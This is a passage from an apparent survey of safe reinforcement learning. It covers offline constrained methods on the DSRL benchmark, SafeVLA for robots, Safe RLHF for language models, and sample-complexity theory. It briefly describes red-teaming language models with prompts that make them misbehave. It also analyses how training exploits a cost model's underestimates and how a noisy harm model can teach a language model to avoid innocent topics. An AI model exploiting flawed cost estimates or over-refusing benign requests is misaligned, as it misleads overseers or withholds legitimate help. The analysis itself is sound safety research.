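(2C / (1 − γ)²) · (√(e₁/2) + √(e₂/2))

C is the largest possible cost of a step. e₁ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final policy and the CVAE's safe policy, and e₂ is the divergence between the safe policy and the best policy within the limit. With γ = 0.99, C = 1 and both divergences at 0.01, the bound is about 2,800, although the discounted total cost can never exceed 100. For the bound to fall to 1, both divergences would have to be about a billionth. Like CPO's bound, it is too loose for estimating costs. Also, nobody can check e₂, because the best policy is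 unknown.

According to another theorem, the excess cost disappears as the amount of data grows, and halving the error takes roughly 16 times as much data. One step in the proof does not hold in general. It replaces the states that the best policy visits with the states in the data, on the grounds that the ratio between the two frequencies averages 1. But if the best policy spends half its time in a state that makes up 1% of the data, errors in that state matter 50 times as much for that policy as they do in an average over the data. Any offline guarantee depends on how well the data cover the states the best policy visits, and the proof does not account for this.

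### DSRL: 38 tasks with recorded costs

The evidence for LSPC and competing methods comes mostly from DSRL, a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) presented in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has 21 tasks from Safety Gymnasium, 8 from Bullet Safety Gym and 9 from the driving simulator MetaDrive. Bullet Safety Gym has similar robots to Safety Gymnasium but shorter episodes.

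The DSRL team collected data by training agents online with CPO, PID-controlled Lagrangian methods and other constrained algorithms while varying the cost limit. It then thinned out trajectories with similar rewards and costs, leaving more than 75,000. The demonstrators are therefore agents trained under constraints, and the scores of offline methods don't count the violations those agents committed while learning.

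DSRL scales reward so that 0 is the lowest return recorded for the task and 1 is the highest. Normalised cost is the policy's average total cost per episode divided by the cost limit, so a value of 1 or less meets the limit. DSRL tests each method at three cost limits per task: 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. The published score averages the results over the three limits, with three training runs and 20 test episodes for each.

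This average can hide a broken constraint. Suppose a MetaDrive policy has a total cost of 17 whatever the limit. Its normalised costs are 1.7, 0.85 and 0.425, which average 0.99. The benchmark counts it as safe, although it exceeds the strictest limit by 70%.

### Cloning safe trajectories against learning from costs

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on the same data. BC-All clones every trajectory, while BC-Safe clones only those whose total cost is within the limit. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag each add a Lagrange multiplier to an offline Q-learning method that keeps the policy close to recorded actions. Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) treats out-of-distribution actions as unsafe. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent steps and the designer's target reward and cost.

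The table gives the average normalised reward, then the average normalised cost. The last column leaves out tasks with a reward below 0.05, where the agent achieved almost nothing.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit (of 38) | With reward of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 | 7 | 7 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 | 31 | 29 |
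| CDT | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 | 21 | 21 |
| CPQ | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 | 20 | 6 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39, 2.70 | 0.48, 3.80 | 0.02, 0.39 | 14 | 6 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 | 8 | 8 |

BC-Safe, the simplest of the methods that use costs, met the limit most often by a wide margin, but it earned less reward, especially in MetaDrive. The data also suit it well, because they contain many trajectories from agents trained to stay within various limits. BC-Safe would have little to copy from logs with few safe trajectories. A designer who changes the limit also has to filter the data and train again.

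BC-Safe can exceed the cost limit even when every label is correct. Suppose half the trips in the delivery robot's logs use the short route. A short trip costs 8 if people are in the corridor and 0 if not, and the two cases are equally likely. With a limit of 1, the filter keeps all the long trips and the half of the short trips that cost 0. A third of the remaining trips are short, so the cloned policy has an average cost of 4/3.

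The same kind of luck can mislead CDT. If the designer asks for a reward of 10 at zero cost, the only matching trips in the logs are those that took the short route and happened to incur no cost, so the model takes the short route and has an average cost of 4. Liu and colleagues observed that CDT struggled in complex tasks where chance plays a large part, and this kind of luck may be one reason. CDT's average reward was higher than BC-Safe's in all three simulators, but it met the cost limit on ten fewer tasks. However, one CDT model can work with several cost limits.

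### Why the multiplier goes wrong offline

Online Lagrangian methods adjust the multiplier λ using the costs the agent incurs. An offline method cannot run the policy, so it adjusts λ using a learned estimate of the policy's cost.

Suppose the two-route robot's cost network estimates the short route's cost as 0.8 instead of 4. This is under the limit of 1, so λ stays at zero and the robot always takes the short route. More training on the same data won't raise λ, because no new costs are observed. Now suppose the network is right about the short route but estimates the long route's cost as 1.2 instead of 0. Every policy then seems to break the constraint, so λ keeps rising until reward no longer affects the choice. The two-route robot only becomes too cautious, but an agent on a real task can end up hardly moving.

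Liu and colleagues point out that small errors of this kind rarely matter in ordinary offline learning. Adding the same amount to every action's estimated reward doesn't change which action is best, but adding it to every estimated cost can change whether a policy appears to meet the cost limit. The errors are also systematic, because a policy trained to seek high reward at low estimated cost tends to choose actions whose costs the network underestimates.

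The results fit this account. In MetaDrive, BEAR-Lag stayed within every cost limit but earned almost no reward, while BCQ-Lag earned a good reward at twice the permitted cost, even though both used the same kind of multiplier. CPQ has no multiplier but also relies on cost estimates. Its cost was 12.5 times the limit in one button-pressing task, and in MetaDrive it earned less reward than the worst recorded trajectory.

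### TraC: sorting trajectories instead of predicting costs

Trajectory classification (TraC), the method of Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, uses costs only to sort trajectories. The desirable set contains the safe trajectories with the highest rewards, such as the top half. The undesirable set contains all the unsafe ones and, in some tasks, the safe ones with the lowest rewards. TraC first clones all the data to get a reference policy, π_ref, then scores each trajectory by

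Σ γ^t α log( π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) )

where α is a scaling factor. The score is high if the new policy π is more likely than the reference to act in this way. TraC converts the score into a probability that the trajectory is desirable and trains π to make these probabilities match the labels, which makes desirable behaviour more likely and undesirable behaviour less so. There is no cost value to misjudge, and the push away from an unsafe trajectory fades once its score is low, whereas SAFER's can continue without end. Gong and colleagues report average rewards of 0.40, 0.61 and 0.53 in Safety Gymnasium, Bullet Safety Gym and MetaDrive, all higher than BC-Safe's. Their full results show TraC within the limit on 34 of the 38 tasks. It depends heavily on the reference policy. When the team skipped the cloning step in Bullet Safety Gym, the average reward fell to 0.12 and the average cost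 rose from about half the limit to 2.7 times the limit. Sorting by outcome also leaves TraC exposed to lucky trajectories.

### LSPC's results, and what stricter limits do to them

Koirala and colleagues tested LSPC on 28 of the DSRL tasks, using published results for the other methods. They left out all eight tasks with the Point robot and two in which a car drives in circles. TraC and all of Liu and colleagues' methods had exceeded the limit in both of those car tasks. The table again gives average reward, then average cost. FISOR, a 2024 method, is designed to avoid violations altogether rather than keep their total under a limit.

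| Method | Safety Gymnasium (11 tasks) | Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.38, 0.51 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.55, 0.85 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| FISOR | 0.30, 0.11 | 0.39, 0.03 | 0.36, 0.08 |
| LSPC-S | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.32, 0.04 | 0.67, 0.17 |
| LSPC-O | 0.40, 0.27 | 0.54, 0.20 | 0.72, 0.29 |

LSPC-O met the cost limit on all 28 tasks, while BC-Safe met it on 24. LSPC-O earned much more reward than BC-Safe only in MetaDrive. In the other simulators, it earned barely more reward but had a much lower cost. LSPC-S, which is supposed to be more cautious, exceeded the cost limit on one task, in which a two-legged robot walks under a speed limit. LSPC-O had almost no cost on that task.

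In another test, the team trained one agent on recordings of light traffic on easy roads and another on recordings of dense traffic on hard roads, then ran both in other MetaDrive settings. Both kept their average costs under all the limits, though the agent trained on the easy-road recordings earned less reward in heavier traffic and on harder roads.

LSPC does not take a cost limit as an input, so the same policy was tested against all three limits, and averaging over them improved its results. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, published in November 2026, retested it on 26 tasks with limits of 10 in Safety Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, half of DSRL's strictest. LSPC met these limits on only 15 tasks. The stricter limits alone could explain the drop, since Koirala and colleagues' own scores, converted back into total costs,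 also put LSPC-O within the new limits on 15 of the 26 tasks, though not exactly the same ones.

The November paper attributes part of the difficulty to exponential weights like LSPC's, which magnify errors. With λ = 2, a cost estimate that is too low by 1 multiplies an action's weight by 7.4. The paper's own method, FOCAL, also uses a CVAE but adjusts its actions directly along the slope of the estimates. In states that seem safe, it moves towards higher reward while staying near the recorded action, and in states where a violation seems unavoidable, it moves towards less harm. When it acts, it generates several candidate actions, discards those that seem unsafe and takes the most rewarding of the rest. When FOCAL used exponential weights instead, its costs varied more during training and exceeded the limit at several points in two tasks.

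### The benchmark at the end of 2026

FOCAL and FISOR both met the stricter limits on all 26 tasks. FOCAL earned more reward in Safety Gymnasium (0.47 against 0.33) and Bullet Safety Gym (0.54 against 0.39), and about the same in MetaDrive. These results are averages over three training runs, and single runs can be much worse. In one task where a car drives to a series of goals, FOCAL's normalised cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10. Because costs cannot be negative, a spread that large across three runs means that one run had nearly twice the permitted cost and the others had almost none.

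FOCAL's 26 tasks exclude the Point robot, the two circling tasks that TraC failed, and two pushing tasks. *DexDICE* (2026) covers 38 tasks in a re-curated version of DSRL and learns from ten high-reward trajectories and ten safe ones alongside the full dataset. It met the limit on 31 tasks and earned the most reward of any safe method on 19. The best published counts can't be ranked against each other because the data, limits and tasks differ. They are 34 of 38 for TraC under the original limits, 31 of 38 for *DexDICE* on altered data, and 26 of 26 for FOCAL under stricter limits on a smaller selection of tasks.

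In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) object that training a generative model first, as LSPC does, takes a lot of extra computation. Their method needs no such model and replaces the multiplier with a remaining cost budget, much like the allowance in probabilistic shields. It removes any action whose lowest achievable future cost exceeds that budget. They report that it matches or outperforms leading methods while staying safe. But the lowest achievable cost is estimated from the data, so an underestimate can still let a dangerous action through.

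Other recent work addresses the practical weaknesses of BC-Safe and CDT. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an adaptive cost penalty to a sequence model so that one policy can work under several cost limits, and reports a better balance of reward and cost than earlier methods. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) seeks statistical guarantees for the choice of safe data. If its method cannot certify a selection, it falls back on a conservative one and issues an explicit refusal, which at least warns the designer before the policy acts.

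## Adding constraints to models pretrained on demonstrations

Some models first learn to imitate demonstrations, then train by trial and error under a constraint that limits harm. SafeVLA, for robots, and Safe RLHF, for language models, both work this way. Both papers report harm before and after the second stage, so their results also show how safe the models were after imitation alone.

### Five kinds of accident in a simulated house

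A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "find a bed", and outputs robot actions. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from SPOC, a VLA trained to imitate millions of frames of experts taking shortest paths in simulated houses. The robot has 600 steps to find an object, pick one up, or do both in sequence ("fetching").

Programs in the simulator watch for five kinds of unsafe event.

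| Event | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides in a spot where it can reach few of the surrounding points |
| Blind spot | The robot hits an object that it saw recently but cannot see now |
| Fragile collection | The robot touches and disturbs something in a dense cluster of movable objects |
| Critical point | The robot disturbs an object so unstable that a tiny push would move it |
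| Dangerous equipment | The robot touches and disturbs a listed hazard, such as a gas canister |

Each event costs 1. When an event unfolds over several steps, the last step carries the whole cost.

Training can only correct mistakes that the robot makes during training, so the team designed scenes to provoke them. It used 150,000 generated houses and 800,000 object models, with many narrow corners and precariously placed objects. A robot trained in one-room scenes without these hazards had an average cost of 5.0 in the object-finding test and found the object 65% of the time, compared with 1.9 and 87% for the full method. The one-room scenes also had simpler layouts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the hazards.

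### Imitation, reward and a cost limit compared

The second stage uses PPO-Lagrangian, with one multiplier for the sum of all five costs. The team set the cost limit at 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, a baseline that fine-tunes the same imitation model by reinforcement learning for task success alone. Another baseline subtracts the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from FLaRe's reward. The table gives the success rate, then the average cost per episode, in houses the robots had not seen.

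| Training | Finding | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (SPOC) | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| Reward-only fine-tuning (FLaRe) | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a fixed penalty | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| Fine-tuning with a cost limit (SafeVLA) | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

The SPOC robot, trained by imitation, had about ten unsafe events per episode even when picking up an object directly in front of it, a task it usually completed. Fine-tuning on reward alone (FLaRe) made the robot far more capable but tripled its safety cost on the fetching task. Adding a cost limit, as SafeVLA does, cut safety cost by 81% to 95% compared with FLaRe. SafeVLA's success rates were also slightly higher, but with about 200 test episodes per task, the differences could be due to chance.

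Better perception did not make imitation safe either. When the team gave one imitation-only model the exact position of its target in the image, the model found the target 82% of the time instead of 58%, but its cost rose from 14.6 to 23.5. These results apply to models trained on demonstrations that took the shortest route. The team did not train a model on deliberately careful demonstrations, and such a model might have started from a much lower cost.

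In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues varied the cost limit in the object-finding task. With a limit of 10% of FLaRe's cost, the robot had a cost of 1.2 and still matched FLaRe's success rate of 82.2%, so most of FLaRe's unsafe behaviour on this task did not help it succeed. With a limit of 50%, the robot's cost was 5.9 and its success rate was 86.8%, almost the same as with the 20% limit.

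A limit defined relative to an unsafe robot can still be lenient. For fetching, the limit of 20% of FLaRe's cost allows about 8.7 unsafe events per episode. SafeVLA's result of 8.1 meets that limit, but another table in the paper lists the same robot's cost as 9.0, which would exceed it.

Adding up the five costs also lets improvement in one kind of accident hide deterioration in another:

| Cost per episode | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
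|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.45 | 7.79 | 0.54 |
| Blind spot | 5.05 | 3.73 | 1.09 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Fragile collection | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Critical point | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Zhang and colleagues describe a substantial reduction in every category. This is true compared with SPOC, but SafeVLA disturbed dangerous equipment about three times as often as FLaRe did. These events were rare enough that the difference could be due to chance, but nothing in the training objective would have prevented it, because the objective assigns the same cost to touching a gas canister as to bumping into a wall. The team chose equal costs for simplicity and suggests weighting them by severity in future.

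### When the house or the instruction changes

The team changed the colours, lighting and materials of the test houses, separately and all together. Success fell by only a few percentage points on average, and costs stayed well below FLaRe's costs in normal houses. But if the cost limit is 20% of FLaRe's cost in the main table, SafeVLA exceeded it in seven of the twelve combinations of task and visual change. In fetching with new colours, for example, its cost rose to 15.3. The constraint applies to the average cost over the training houses, which can differ from the average over other houses.

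Results were similar when the instructions used synonyms for the usual words. SafeVLA found the object 75% of the time at a cost of 2.5, while FLaRe's success rate fell to 57% and its cost rose to 41.5. In other environments, chosen so that no robot could complete the task, the average cost was 71.7 for FLaRe, 14.6 for SPOC and 2.2 for SafeVLA. SafeVLA tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop.

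Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety has become largely independent of success, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for lower costs. Failed episodes still tended to have higher costs, with a correlation of −0.18 between cost and success, compared with −0.39 for FLaRe. They treat the weaker correlation as absent because its p-value of 0.014 is not significant at the 1% level, though it would be at the more usual 5% level.

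Another test used five new safety rules that GPT-4 proposed after analysing unsafe behaviour. SafeVLA's total cost under these rules was 0.5, against 11.1 for FLaRe. But the original rules caught at least 95% of the events that the new ones flagged, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of harm. The team also ran a policy on a real two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles while picking up an object, but they reported no success rates or costs.

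Later work tries to replace the average with something closer to a check on each state. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a safety critic from camera images, using danger scores from a vision-language model. The robot pursues reward in states that the critic rates as safe and learns to recover when near unsafe ones, much as in Recovery RL. Across five benchmarks, its cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. *VLSA* (2025) leaves the VLA unchanged and adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot acts. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark with 13 safety categories, found that even the strongest VLAs still often complete tasks unsafely and that weaker ones fail more dangerously.

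### Safe RLHF: learning the cost from people

No program can reliably count harmful sentences the way a simulator counts collisions, so in *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) learned the cost from human judgements. They started from Alpaca-7B, a language model trained to imitate 52,000 examples of instructions and responses.

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then fine-tunes the language model to earn a high predicted reward. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to rank the responses separately on each quality. The crowdworkers also labelled each response as safe or unsafe.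 A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm.

The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings by minimising

−log σ(R(better) − R(worse)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, with the more harmful response in first place. It also has a term for each safety label,

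−log σ(s · C(response)), where s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one

This term makes a cost of zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Rankings alone can't set that boundary because they only show which response is more harmful. If two responses have costs of 2 and −1, the model predicts a 95% chance that people will rank the first as more harmful, since σ(3) = 0.95, and a 27% chance that the second is unsafe, since σ(−1) = 0.27.

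Ideally every response would have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, Dai and colleagues limited the average instead. If J is the average cost minus the limit, the multiplier update is

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ J

Updating ln λ rather than λ keeps λ positive without a cut-off at zero. Suppose the limit is −3, the average cost is −1, λ is 1 and α is 0.04. Then J is 2, ln λ rises by 0.08, and λ becomes 1.08. If the average cost were −5, λ would fall to 0.92.

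A limit on average cost is weaker here than in the robot tasks because these costs can be negative, so safe responses can offset harmful ones. For example, nine very safe responses with a cost of −5 and one very harmful response with a cost of 10 average −3.5, which meets a limit of −3. If costs were never negative, a low average would guarantee that serious harm is rare.

### Three rounds of training

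Dai and colleagues ran the process three times. In each round they generated responses with the latest model, had crowdworkers judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model with PPO. A Kullback–Leibler penalty, like the one SPiRL uses for skills, kept the language model close to its version at the start of the round. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the latest model with prompts designed to make it misbehave (red-teaming) and added the prompts that worked to the training set, which served the same purpose as SafeVLA's hazardous houses. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

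Human evaluators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Many of the test prompts came from the 14 harm categories or from red-teaming, so these figures don't measure how often either model is harmful in ordinary use. In pairwise comparisons by people, the final model gained 238 Elo points for harmlessness and 364 for helpfulness, which means people would prefer it to Alpaca about 80% of the time for harmlessness and 89% for helpfulness. Comparisons judged by GPT-4 gave similar results. Since helpfulness also improved, the final model had not become less harmful just by refusing to answer.

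The constraint does not account for all the gains, because each round also added new human judgements. Two comparisons from the first round give more specific evidence about the constraint's effect. Training on a single combined preference improved helpfulness but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did. The team also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high penalties improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even moderate penalties did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

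### Errors in a learned cost

SafeVLA's programs can omit a type of harm, but they apply their rules consistently. A learned cost model can also misjudge the harms it was trained to recognise, and training then adjusts λ using the wrong cost. In the final round, the cost model classified 86% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe, and ranked 74% of pairs correctly. The labels were uncertain, since crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 67% of the time.

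A model that judges harm with 86% accuracy becomes less useful as harmful responses become rarer. If 25 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the model misjudges 14% of both the harmful and the harmless ones, it misses 3 or 4 harmful responses and wrongly flags about 137 harmless ones. Most of the responses it flags are therefore harmless, and training a language model on the model's scores can teach it to avoid innocent topics.

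The missed responses are more dangerous than their number suggests because, as in offline learning, training favours whatever the cost estimate wrongly rates as safe. As the language model changes, its responses also become less like the cost model's training data. Dai and colleagues collect new labels in every round, which helps with this, and their human evaluation checks the results without relying on the cost model. The cost model in Safe RLHF can misjudge the harm in a response even when it has the full text, whereas the error in offline learning concerns an action's future consequences.

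### From the average to the tail

Research in 2025 and 2026 kept the separate reward and cost models but changed what the constraint controls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test on held-out data and releases a model only if it meets the limit with high probability. This protects against a model appearing safe because of a lucky sample of prompts, but not against a type of harm that the cost model does not detect.

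*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model's and the imitation model's responses separately, then compares them rank by rank (median with median, worst 1% with worst 1%). The weighted sum of the improvements must reach a target. If all the weight is on the highest costs, the method aims to reduce the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst responses. The sum ignores ranks where the new model is worse, so the guarantee of lower risk holds fully only if none of those ranks carries weight.

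The RAD experiments used a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the same kinds of human judgements as Safe RLHF. The cost model rated 55% of responses as safe after imitation alone, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% after RAD with CVaR weights. With equal weights on all ranks, RAD reached 92%, no better than Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had lower costs than Safe RLHF among its worst responses but a higher average cost, and its responses tended to be less helpful.

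The cost model that produced these percentages had also guided the training, so HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, provides a more independent test. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' responses to these prompts and rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of them and more harmful on 25%, a difference well within the variation between three training runs. A version with weights that rise gradually towards the tail did better, with 30% rated less harmful and 21% more harmful. All versions clearly beat imitation alone. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from having a constraint at all, and the choice between average and tail made a smaller difference.

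Another successor, *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji and colleagues, 2025), extends the method to models that take images as well as text, and reports improvements of about 34% in both safety and helpfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies it while the language model generates a response, balancing reward against cost without changing the model's weights.

### What the demonstrations contribute

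In both systems, imitation gives the model initial skills that reinforcement learning can build on. SafeVLA's robot receives a reward only for completing the task, so a robot that began with random actions would almost never fetch an object and would have little to learn from. A language model that began with random words would have even less. The constraint then changes how the model uses its abilities. This is clearest in SafeVLA's pick-up task, where the imitation model already succeeded 86% of the time and constrained reinforcement learning cut its safety cost by 96%.

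The division is less clear in fetching, where imitation alone succeeded only 14% of the time and most of the skill came from the second stage. Demonstrations are also not always necessary. Poliformer, a navigation model trained from scratch by reinforcement learning without a constraint, found the object 80% of the time, and its cost of 9.2 was lower than that of SPOC or FLaRe. Neither team trained a model from scratch under the same constraint, so the experiments do not show how much of the final safety depends on starting from demonstrations.

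Starting from imitation also does not prevent accidents during the second stage. In the object-finding task, SafeVLA's average cost took about a million steps to fall below the limit. Episodes lasted at most 600 steps, so this involved at least 1,600 episodes and several thousand unsafe events, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a home. Safe RLHF could generate harmful drafts without anyone acting on them, although crowdworkers had to read them.

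## What each method assumes about the environment

The methods described so far need different things from the designer and offer different guarantees in return, as the table shows.

| Method | Source of the safety signal | Violations in training | Knowledge of the dynamics | Recorded data | Safe option that must exist | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Cost at every step, during training | Tolerated | None | None | A policy that meets the limit on average | None for the algorithm in practice |
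| CPO | Cost at every step, during training | Tolerated, though each update aims to stay near the limit | None | None | A policy that meets the limit on average | A bound on average cost, too loose to use |
| Zero-tolerance shield | Written rule, before training | None | Every possible transition that affects safety | None | A safe action in every state the agent can reach under the shield | No violation while the model holds |
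| Shield with a risk allowance | Written rule, before training | Within the permitted risk | Transition probabilities, or ranges for them | None, or samples of every action | A policy within the permitted risk | A limit on the total probability of failure |
| Recovery RL | Recorded violations, then new ones in training | Tolerated, but fewer | None | Recordings that include violations | A safe action in every state (for the proof) | Only with an exact critic and full coverage |
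| SAFER | Labels on recordings, before online training | Tolerated and unpenalised | None | Labelled safe and unsafe actions | A safe action in every state (for the proof) | None without assuming most of the conclusion |
| SSkP | Violations in demonstrations, then in training | Tolerated | None | Demonstrations with some violations | None, since the planner takes the least risky skill it finds | None |
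| LSPC | Costs in the recordings | None, since the agent does not act | None | Recordings with rewards and costs | Safe actions in the data | A bound on average cost, too loose to use |
| SafeVLA and Safe RLHF | Programs or a learned cost model, in the second stage | Tolerated in a simulator or in unpublished drafts | None, though SafeVLA needs a simulator | Demonstrations, plus human judgements for Safe RLHF | A policy that meets the limit on average | None, only measured results |

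In their survey, Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee for CPO, PPO-Lagrangian or Recovery RL, either during training or after convergence.

### Room under the cost limit

Most proofs about CMDPs assume the Slater condition, which requires some policy to meet the limit with room to spare. The room is

ζ = d − (the lowest J_C(π) that any policy can achieve)

and the condition is ζ > 0. The delivery robot's long route costs nothing and its limit is 1 per trip, so it has ζ = 1.

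Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many samples an algorithm needs when it can query a simulator about any state and action. They compared two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may fall short of the best reward by ε and exceed the cost limit by ε. Under strict feasibility, it may still lose ε of reward but must not exceed the limit at all. With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

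relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²)

The relaxed figure is the same as for ordinary reinforcement learning, so a constraint adds almost no difficulty if small excesses are acceptable. The strict figure is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². If each step adds at most 1 to the constrained quantity and γ = 0.99, the discounted total can reach 100. Strict feasibility then takes about 4 times as many samples as relaxed feasibility when the room ζ is 50, about 100 times as many when it is 10, and about 10,000 times as many when it is 1. Vaswani and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

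Changing the costs of the robot's routes shows where the square comes from. Suppose the long route has a cost of 0.9 and the short one 1.3, with the same rewards of 6 and 10. The best policy still takes the short route on 25% of trips, for an average reward of 7 and an average cost of 1, but ζ has fallen from 1 to 0.1. To allow for errors in its cost estimates, the robot aims for an average cost of 0.95 instead of 1. With the original costs, this margin reduces the short trips to 23.75% and the reward to 6.95. With the new costs, it reduces them to 12.5% and the reward to 6.5, a loss ten times as large. To keep the loss at 0.05, the robot would need a margin of 0.005 and cost estimates ten times as precise. That takes about 100 times as many trips, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of trips.

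A real agent usually cannot query any state it likes and has to reach states by acting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that the number of training episodes needed in this setting depends on ζ in the same way. Its "zero violation" applies to the average cost of the returned policy, which picks one of the policies used in training at random for each episode. Some of those policies may exceed the limit as long as the average stays within it. The result therefore provides little information about harm during training.

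When ζ = 0, the limit equals the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. Suppose the limit is 1 and the robot has two similar routes, one with a cost of 1 and the other 1.01. However many trips it has recorded, it could still pick the one that exceeds the limit. More generally, Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) proved in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* that without the Slater condition, every algorithm learning from offline data has some problem on which its expected excess cost is above zero, although the excess can shrink as the data grow.

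*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) calls it a mild condition that some policy must stay strictly below the cost limit, because a designer who knows that some policy meets the limit can loosen it slightly. But if the designer raises the limit from 1 to 1.05, the guarantee applies to 1.05, and a margin of only 0.05 still requires a lot of data. If costs cannot be negative, no policy can stay below a limit of zero, so these results do not cover a requirement of no violations at all, and shields need a different kind of proof.

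### Coverage as a ratio

Offline guarantees depend on coverage, which Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, define by comparing two frequencies. Let μ_π(s, a) be the share of time, discounted in the usual way, that policy π spends taking action a in state s. Let μ_D(s, a) be the share of the data with that state and action. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

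C(π) = max over s, a of μ_π(s, a) / μ_D(s, a)

A value of 1 means the data match the policy's behaviour exactly, and large values mean the policy often does things that are rare in the data.

The delivery robot makes only one choice per trip, so its ratios are easy to calculate. The best permitted policy takes the short route on 25% of trips. If 5% of the logged trips are short, this policy's coefficient is 25/5 = 5. If 1% are short, it is 25, and if none are, it is infinite. The policy "always long" has a coefficient of 1 when every logged trip is long. Logs from a demonstrator so careful that they always take the long route therefore fully cover the safest policy but do not cover the best permitted one. They are enough for copying the demonstrator, but they give no basis for taking any of the risk that the limit allows.

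Chen and colleagues proved that the data an offline CMDP learner needs grow in proportion to C*, which is essentially this coefficient for the best policy. With S states, A actions and I constraints, any algorithm needs at least about

min(SA, S + I) · C* / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples in the worst case. Logs with 1% short trips must therefore be about five times as large as logs with 5%. Their own algorithm comes within a factor of about 1/(1 − γ) of this minimum and, given the Slater condition, meets the limit with high probability. It excludes any policy whose coefficient is above a chosen maximum. With 5% short trips in the logs and a maximum of 3, the robot may take the short route on at most 15% of trips, which earns 6.6. A designer who does not know C* can start with a low maximum and double it until the result passes a check and the reward stops improving.

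If C* is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the recorded behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes this to a 2021 proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues for ordinary rewards. The same limit applies to a constrained learner meant to earn more reward than its demonstrators did.

Lagrangian methods need even better coverage when they work offline. To adjust λ, they must estimate the cost of every policy they pass through on the way to the best one. The two-route learner alternates between "always long" and "always short". With 5% short trips in the logs, "always short" has a coefficient of 20, four times that of the best mixture. Ko and colleagues avoid these intermediate estimates by searching directly over how often a policy should take each action in each state. Their guarantee requires coverage of only one optimal policy, but it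 also assumes that the learner's functions can represent the right answers. The resulting policy earns close to the best reward, but its cost may be slightly over the limit.

### Why the first violation needs prior knowledge

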